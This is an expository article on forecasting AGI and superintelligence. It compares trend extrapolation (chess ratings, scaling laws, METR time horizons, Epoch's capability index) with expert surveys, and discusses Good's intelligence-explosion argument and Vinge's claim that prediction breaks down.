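# Forecasting superintelligence: where trend extrapolation works and where it fails

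## What forecasters mean by narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Forecasting superintelligence means estimating when machines will far outperform people at almost everything, how capable they will be, and what they will do. AI forecasters mainly either extrapolate trends, by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, or ask people who know the field for estimates and pool the answers. They have used both methods to forecast programs that do one thing, such as play chess, and now use them to estimate when AI will reach roughly human ability. Writers disagree about whether either method can forecast AI beyond that level. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued from the early 1980s that the models people use to predict the future stop applying once something more intelligent than people exists.

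The disagreement is hard to follow without fixed terms, since two people who argue about "AGI by 2030" often have different machines in mind.

### Three kinds of machine, and how to judge a forecast about each

A narrow AI system performs one kind of task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is a common example. In 2024, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by the share of people they outperform at a task. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the scale: a competent system beats more than half of people, an expert one more than 90%, a virtuoso one more than 99%, and a superhuman one everyone. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go and below competent at everything else. Forecasts about narrow AI are easy to judge because the task usually comes with its own rules, so people don't have to agree on what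 intelligence is. For example, a 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion before 2000 would have proved correct when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions set different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets it at about the intelligence of a median human, and adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

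Survey researchers have tried to avoid the term "AGI". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a definition that was based on behaviour and not associated with any camp. One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Later surveys kept the name but required machines to outperform people at every task.

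If someone forecasts AGI by 2030, an auditor could check the forecast under the profit definition, but under Müller and Bostrom's, somebody would have to compare the machine with ordinary workers in one profession after another. The results could easily differ. A company might earn the $100 billion from a product that nobody would call general, or lose money on a machine as able as a typical professional. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when widely sold products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The choice of target can matter more to a forecast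 than anything the forecaster knows about AI. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for HLMI.

Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) suggests that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

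A forecast about superintelligence is much harder to judge. Müller and Bostrom asked their experts how likely it was that, within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answer was 75%. Anyone judging this forecast would first have to settle the year in which HLMI arrived, the same problem that arises with AGI forecasts. They would then have to compare the machine with the best living practitioner of each profession and decide whether the margin was large enough to count as "greatly", which the question doesn't define.

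A single outcome also can't prove a forecast of 75% wrong, because the forecast allows for both possibilities. Forecasters rarely commit to a single date. They give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all the possible dates, including "never". The median of a distribution is the date with half of the probability on either side of it, and the median of a group is its middle answer. Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the group medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean of the 50% answers was 2081, four decades later than the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise the mean much more than the median. The spread can tell a reader more than the median does. Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of volunteers, asks about the gap between a weak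 form of AGI and the first superintelligence in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021). In July 2025 the median forecast was about 30 months, but the middle half of the distribution ran from 8 months to ten years, and 12% of it lay beyond fifty years. Such forecasts can be right or wrong in their calibration, which means that of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Checking calibration requires many settled forecasts. A weather forecaster collects one a day, while the Metaculus question opened in 2021 and is scheduled to settle in 2200.

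### When it arrives, how capable it is, and what it does

All of these numbers concern dates, but people want to know more than the date. In the early 1990s, for example, people could ask when a chess program would beat the world champion, how strong the program would be, and which move it would play in a given position. A forecaster might have predicted the date well, the strength fairly well, and the move no better than a typical club player could.

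People discussing superintelligence often confuse these questions. A trend in computing power may give good grounds for predicting the year a machine will arrive, but it doesn't show what the machine will do. The level of capability is a separate question, and Vinge divided it further. He called a human-like mind that merely runs much faster "weakly superhuman", and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality, which he admitted he could not describe precisely. He asked whether a dog's mind, enormously sped up, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's life. A forecast that a machine will think a million times faster than a person therefore doesn't establish whether it will be strongly superhuman.

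A forecast of what a superintelligence would do can be about its particular actions or about their outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes writers who consider it impossible to predict precisely what a superintelligence outside human control would do, but who tend to forecast that human civilisation would not survive it. These two views are consistent, but confidence about the outcome needs its own argument.

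### Good's argument that machines would come to design machines

The argument for expecting AI to far exceed human level, and to do so soon after reaching it, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
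3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and would produce better machines again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which human intelligence "would be left far behind".

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

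If one accepts the definition, the steps up to the third are hard to reject. A critic can dispute the definition, though, and Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. The rest of the argument depends mostly on machines repeatedly designing better ones. Chalmers points out that a machine able to design a better one may not do so. He lists what he calls defeaters, including disasters, a lack of inclination, and deliberate prevention by people or by the machines. Even if each machine is better than the last, the improvements could shrink, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, which keeps rising but never reaches 2. Good's argument doesn't justify his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

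The four steps don't imply a date, and Good guessed separately that the machine would come within the twentieth century. The steps do affect the kind of reasoning a forecaster can use afterwards, as Good noticed. He said the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to say anything about the later ones. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thus placed the limit of prediction one generation later than Vinge would.

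### Vinge's claim that extrapolation breaks down

Vinge ran into the limit of extrapolation while trying to write fiction, as he described in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. After publishing "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966, he wanted to write a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that Vinge could not write this story and neither could anyone else. Vinge took this as a general lesson, writing that the creation of intelligences greater than our own is "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

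Vinge had already published the idea in January 1983, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its *Singularity* entry. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and said that it "makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) extended the problem from novelists to everyone, calling the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two afterwards, and offered the rise of humankind among the animals.

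Vinge was less clear about how much he meant to rule out than the quotations suggest. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 2001 retrospective for the magazine *Locus*, he changed this to "in some sense unknowable", because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He used that reason to distinguish his idea from an older one of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of ever faster technical progress approaching a "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that people could not keep up with, whereas he himself traced the unknowability to technology producing something smarter than its makers.

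In practice he was less absolute than the *Wired* sentence. In the 1993 paper he extrapolated the steady improvement of computer hardware to predict that the event would happen between 2005 and 2030. He also wrote that progress afterward would be much faster, that humans might go extinct, and that the new minds would exchange thoughts at rates far beyond speech. He could have said none of this if what followed were completely unknowable. The more defensible reading is that he used a trend to predict when the event would happen, offered analogies about what would follow, and denied that any curve from before the event continues through it.

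### The claim in its strongest form

The strongest version of the claim is that no trend from before superintelligence, and no poll of people, gives useful information about when it will arrive, how capable it will be, or what it will do. Four different reasons support this claim, and people who repeat it seldom say which they are relying on.

Forecasters measure AI largely by comparison with people, and such a scale has a top. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents a version of Morris and colleagues' levels in which the highest grade goes to any system that outperforms 100% of humans. A system that narrowly beats the best person would get the same grade as one that is as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. This is a problem for forecasts of how capable AI will become, but much less of a problem for forecasts of when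 a machine will first reach the top grade.

Good's argument gives another reason extrapolation can fail, which is that the cause of the trend can change. Forecasters fit their curves to measurements of progress made by human researchers on human budgets. If machines take over the research, those curves describe a process that has stopped. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, and how fast, then become unreliable. This could happen well before superintelligence, because AI could do a large share of AI research by then.

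A superintelligent agent may also out-think the forecaster. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play as well as that player, which is the core of what later writers call Vinge's principle. This limits predictions of the agent's particular actions, but not of when it will arrive.

Finally, Sarma and colleagues observe that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so even experts on AI systems have no track record of predicting AGI against which to check their calibration. The problem is worse for superintelligence. It weakens every kind of forecast about such machines. This is a reason to use wide probability distributions, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

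Critics object to Vinge's claim for opposite reasons. Some think he greatly overestimates ordinary forecasting. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main bottleneck to human-level AI was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so extrapolating hardware trends was not a good guide. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. If forecasts are normally this unreliable, forecasting was already failing before the point where Vinge says it breaks down, and superintelligence is not a special case.

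Others think some forecasts would still hold after the singularity. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, which records an online debate hosted by the economist Robin Hanson, one contributor argued that simpler creatures manage to live alongside people by grasping only the aspects of human behaviour that matter to them. People might likewise "draw some simple conclusions" about minds they could never fully understand, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution. This is an argument by analogy, as Vinge's own was, and it doesn't establish which conclusions would be safe to draw. But it puts the burden of proof back on anyone who calls such minds "completely unknowable", since a single reliable forecast about them would refute that claim.

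## How trend extrapolation works, and how well it has done

Some of Vinge's critics think that ordinary forecasting was already failing before superintelligence became a prospect. The record of trend extrapolation is one way to test this. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks a quantity that people have measured for years, plots its logarithm against time, fits a straight line, and reads off the date when the line reaches a chosen level. The logarithm helps because many technical quantities grow by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount, and such growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

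If a quantity is h today and doubles every D days, it will be h × 2^(t/D) after t days and will reach a target H after D × log₂(H/h) days. Going from 1 hour to 32 hours, for example, takes five doublings, or 1,000 days if the doubling time is 200 days. If the forecaster's estimate of today's level is off by a factor of two, the predicted date shifts by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets because it adds up with every doubling. The formula holds only if D stays constant, which past data cannot guarantee.

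### Chess ratings before Deep Blue

Forecasters had an unusually good measure of chess skill in the Elo system, which rates players by their results against each other. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Equal gaps in rating stand for equal ratios in the odds of winning, so the scale is already logarithmic and a forecaster can fit a straight line to the ratings directly.

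Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a rating of roughly 1,500 in 1967, the level of an ordinary club player. Belle, from Bell Labs, reached about 2,250 in 1983, and Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, reached about 2,550 in 1988. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated around 2,800. A line from Mac Hack through Belle reaches that level in about 1995, and one through Deep Thought reaches it in 1993. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997, so both lines were a few years early. The ratings are rough, since they come from few games and from different pools of opponents, but these extrapolations were still much more accurate than predictions made without a trend. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and it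 took almost forty.

The trend continued because chess programs improved mainly by examining more positions, and engineers kept building faster machines. Deep Thought examined roughly 700,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue about 200 million. Extrapolating the trend gave too early a date, partly because looking further ahead adds fewer rating points when a program is already strong.

### Scaling laws predict loss better than skills

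Researchers who train language models can extrapolate a more precise trend, that of training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. This means that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. The relation held over many orders of magnitude of computation.

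OpenAI used the same kind of curve to forecast GPT-4's performance. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most one thousandth. The same method would have failed on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew larger, so extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

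Part of the difficulty is that errors compound across steps. Suppose a problem requires ten correct steps in a row, and the model's accuracy on each step improves smoothly as its loss falls. At 50% accuracy per step it solves 0.1% of the problems, at 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Someone who tracks only the share of problems solved will see almost no progress for a long time and then a jump.

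Loss can also stay flat while skills improve. OpenAI has since published a series of losses for its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the series is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it used little held-out data. A forecaster who knows a future model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart of the losses that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities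 would fall where", which is probably an overstatement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasting AI skills requires a scale that lasts for years, and ordinary benchmarks (standard tests for AI) don't provide one. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of speech recognition. In 2013 someone could have used the scores to estimate those for 2015, but not to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Models also soon reach the top of most tests, and scores on a harder replacement don't continue the old series.

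METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, got around this by rating tasks on how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result automatically. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest take many hours.
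2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. Where too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate.
3. A model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t), where p is the probability of success and t the task's length. The curve falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones.
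5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p = 0.5. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).
6. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about two hours, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

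METR found the exponential trend in the data; its method doesn't build the trend in. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part looks just like an exponential. METR says that small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings for such a curve.

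### Doubling times and what they would have predicted

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again. The estimated doubling time depended heavily on which models were included in the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Date of a one-month horizon |
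|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The dates in the last column come from the formula above, using the doubling times for the new tasks. They start from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The target is 167 hours, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses as a skilled person's working month. Because the target is five doublings away, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the date nearly a year and a half earlier. A forecaster could choose either start year to get the date they want and still claim to be following METR's trend.

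Changing the test tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved from its old task suite to the new one, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the recent trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The seven-month trend would have underestimated Opus 4.5's time horizon by about half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. A doubling time of seven months, or roughly 210 days, gives 60 × 2^(273/210), or about 150 minutes. The 131-day and 89-day doubling times give about 255 and 510 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The two faster trends do better, but METR fitted them to data that include Opus 4.5, so only the seven-month trend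 comes near to being a real forecast. On that trend, a 320-minute horizon should have taken about 500 days to arrive.

Whether the forecast failed depends on which task suite is used. A forecaster in early 2025 would have had only the old suite, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes. Extending the trend from that score would have given a forecast of about 140 minutes for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the old suite, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, so the forecast lies inside the interval. The same trend narrowly fails on the new suite, mostly because the new suite gives more precise measurements.

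A forecast published in advance provides a cleaner test. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). However, the interval on METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its suite contained few tasks that hard.

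In each of these misses, people who extrapolated the long trend underestimated growth, even though they predicted that it would stay rapid and most commentators did not.

### The capability index and its change of slope

The research group Epoch AI uses another scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines many benchmarks by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, using the values that best explain all the scores at once. Models that have taken several benchmarks link the easier ones to the harder ones, so the index can continue after an individual test stops being useful. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that ECI points aren't units of anything outside the index.

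Epoch AI's published scores for the best models rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that earlier rate from GPT-4 would have given a forecast of about 153 for September 2026, 14 points too low.

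This agrees rather well with METR's results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Eight points a year would then mean a doubling every seven or eight months, and 15 points a year would mean one every four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the rule comes from models on both charts. Still, two groups with different methods both find faster growth from about 2024. A forecaster could not have seen the change coming from either trend up to 2023.

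### What the time horizon leaves out

Marcus and Davis (2025), in *The latest AI scaling graph*, object to METR's vertical axis. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. They argue that one could assemble a reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. The four minutes that METR reports for GPT-4 would then depend on which tasks METR happened to choose. They add that no one can use the graph to predict which questions a computer will be able to answer, or when.

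They are largely right about the level of the trend, but the slope is harder to dismiss. If METR had overstated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

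METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length for people. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine this relationship and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them into minutes, the results were almost identical to METR's chart. But they see no reason to assume that the straight line will hold for longer tasks, where difficulty could rise unusually slowly or unusually steeply with length.

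The bigger gap is between ordinary work and METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" and found an average of 3.2 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found the time a task takes humans to be a poor guide to AI success, both in understanding video and in a broad range of economically useful tasks.

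Data from inside the AI companies now make it possible to compare the benchmark trend with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Fitting a rough logistic curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to the benchmark's pace. But it was much shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored more than five hours a year earlier.

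Extrapolation does worse at 80% reliability. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks at 16 minutes and Google's at nine. Extrapolating the benchmark gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer, and he argues that the gap is growing. The same rough curve supports his argument. It gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so the agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly better at finishing short ones reliably. These figures extend the curve far beyond the tasks it is based on, and a few months of data from one company can't settle the matter. Still, METR found very similar 50% and 80% trends on its own tasks, and that may not hold for real work.

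METR has started adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It also reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend on that task while the score is zero.

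### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) distinguishes forecasters who extend AI's present abilities from those who reason from first principles about how hard a task is. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. He thinks its main weakness is with tasks AI can't do at all, where it leads people to imagine the same AI, only somewhat better.

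His evidence is a series of forecasts that went wrong in this way. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would only do what a programmer could specify in rules, just as deep learning (training large neural networks on data) was making that untrue. Later in the decade other economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, and systems that could write and draw appeared afterwards. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do has no entry for programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images.

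Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation takes the 20% of work exposed to language models, assumes that automating 23% of it would be profitable, and applies a cost saving of about 15% to that portion. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better language model. But each input describes the technology as it was when the estimate was made, even though the forecast looks ten years ahead.

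Erdil's alternative starts from the brain, which shows that a physical system can do everything people do with roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. AI companies already have that much computing power, so they must be missing a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations. People had already used some 10^26 to 10^30 operations on their own search, and Erdil supposes that it is equally likely to succeed within each factor of ten between that total and 10^45. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halves this in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

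Erdil's argument against extrapolation is stronger than the proposed replacement. The only reason to give each factor of ten the same probability is the lack of a better option, and the answer depends directly on that choice. Erdil's examples also come from people who extrapolated a description of AI, such as "it follows rules" or "it predicts", rather than fitting a curve to measurements. They show that extrapolating from a list of current abilities works badly. They are weaker evidence about a broad scale like METR's, on which new abilities show up as longer time horizons.

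His method has a further limit when applied to superintelligence. The brain shows that a known amount of computing is enough for human-level performance, but not how much a mind far beyond that level would need.

### When extrapolation has worked

The successful forecasts extrapolated trends with steady causes. Chess programs gained strength as engineers built faster hardware, and loss fell as companies spent more on training. Sarma and colleagues at RAND similarly find that computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware, and scaling laws have predictive value. The forecasts based on ECI and METR's trend were too low when the process changed around 2024, probably in part because of new training methods for reasoning. Another change may be under way. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice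 as fast in October 2026 as a year before, mostly because of help from AI.

The scale also has to extend beyond the level being forecast. Elo ratings do, because a program that no human can match can still play other programs, and the best engines are now rated hundreds of points above any person. By contrast, METR has warned on its tracker since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. A forecaster could still extend the trend line to 167 hours, but nobody could have used those tasks to check whether a model had reached that level.

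The target also has to be a point on the scale, as the world chess champion's rating was. Kwa and colleagues used such a target when they wrote that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Many readers took this as a date for AGI, but neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed position on METR's chart. Before reading a date for superintelligence off the time horizon or the ECI, a forecaster would have to decide which score counts as superintelligent, and can't get that score from the trend.

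## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms can and cannot say

People can guess when a machine will be built even if no one can say where it would fall on a scale, so researchers have often asked experts when human-level AI will arrive instead of fitting a curve. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 such surveys in *Forecasting AI Progress*, starting with one from 1972.

### From three answers to one date

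AI Impacts, a research project that has run the largest series of surveys, asks each respondent for three points on a curve. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will have happened after set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they turn these answers into a forecast. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Then they average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to the milestone happening by year t, the pooled forecast of n respondents is

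F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the date that newspapers usually report is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The date when a survey's pooled forecast reaches 50% may not be one that any respondent would give. Suppose one expert sees a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2040 and another sees a 10% chance. Averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance by 2040, although neither expert thinks the odds are even.

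Zhang and colleagues instead take the median shape and the median scale, the two numbers that define each gamma curve, across all respondents. This gives less weight to extreme answers. When they applied this method to AI Impacts' 2016 survey answers, the date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2058. The method has a larger effect on the far ends of the forecast because it produces a steeper curve.

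Neither method can represent the view that the milestone may never happen, because a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 of their 170 respondents chose "never", and the published averages exclude those answers.

### The main results

Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 for even odds of HLMI depends heavily on whom they asked. They invited four groups to respond in 2012 and 2013, and 31% of the people replied. The largest group of respondents, 72 of the 170, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median was 2040. The other three groups, including one of highly cited AI authors, had medians of 2048 or 2050. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a similar pattern at three conferences in 2018. People at the conference on human-level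 AI gave earlier dates, with more certainty, than people at the two general conferences.

AI Impacts sends its surveys to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It has asked them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It has also asked when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation.

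| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. It covers results that AI Impacts published in September 2026, when the answers were already more than 18 months old, which is a long time in this field.

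The date for all tasks barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Individual forecasts may have changed considerably before 2022. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and for the 49 whose answers they could match, the pooled date had moved from 2062 to 2076 by 2019. With so few people, the change isn't statistically significant, but it was larger than the much-discussed later shift and in the opposite direction.

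Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers also think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the project draws its names from. This probably makes the survey's forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Other samples lean towards earlier dates. One reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety.

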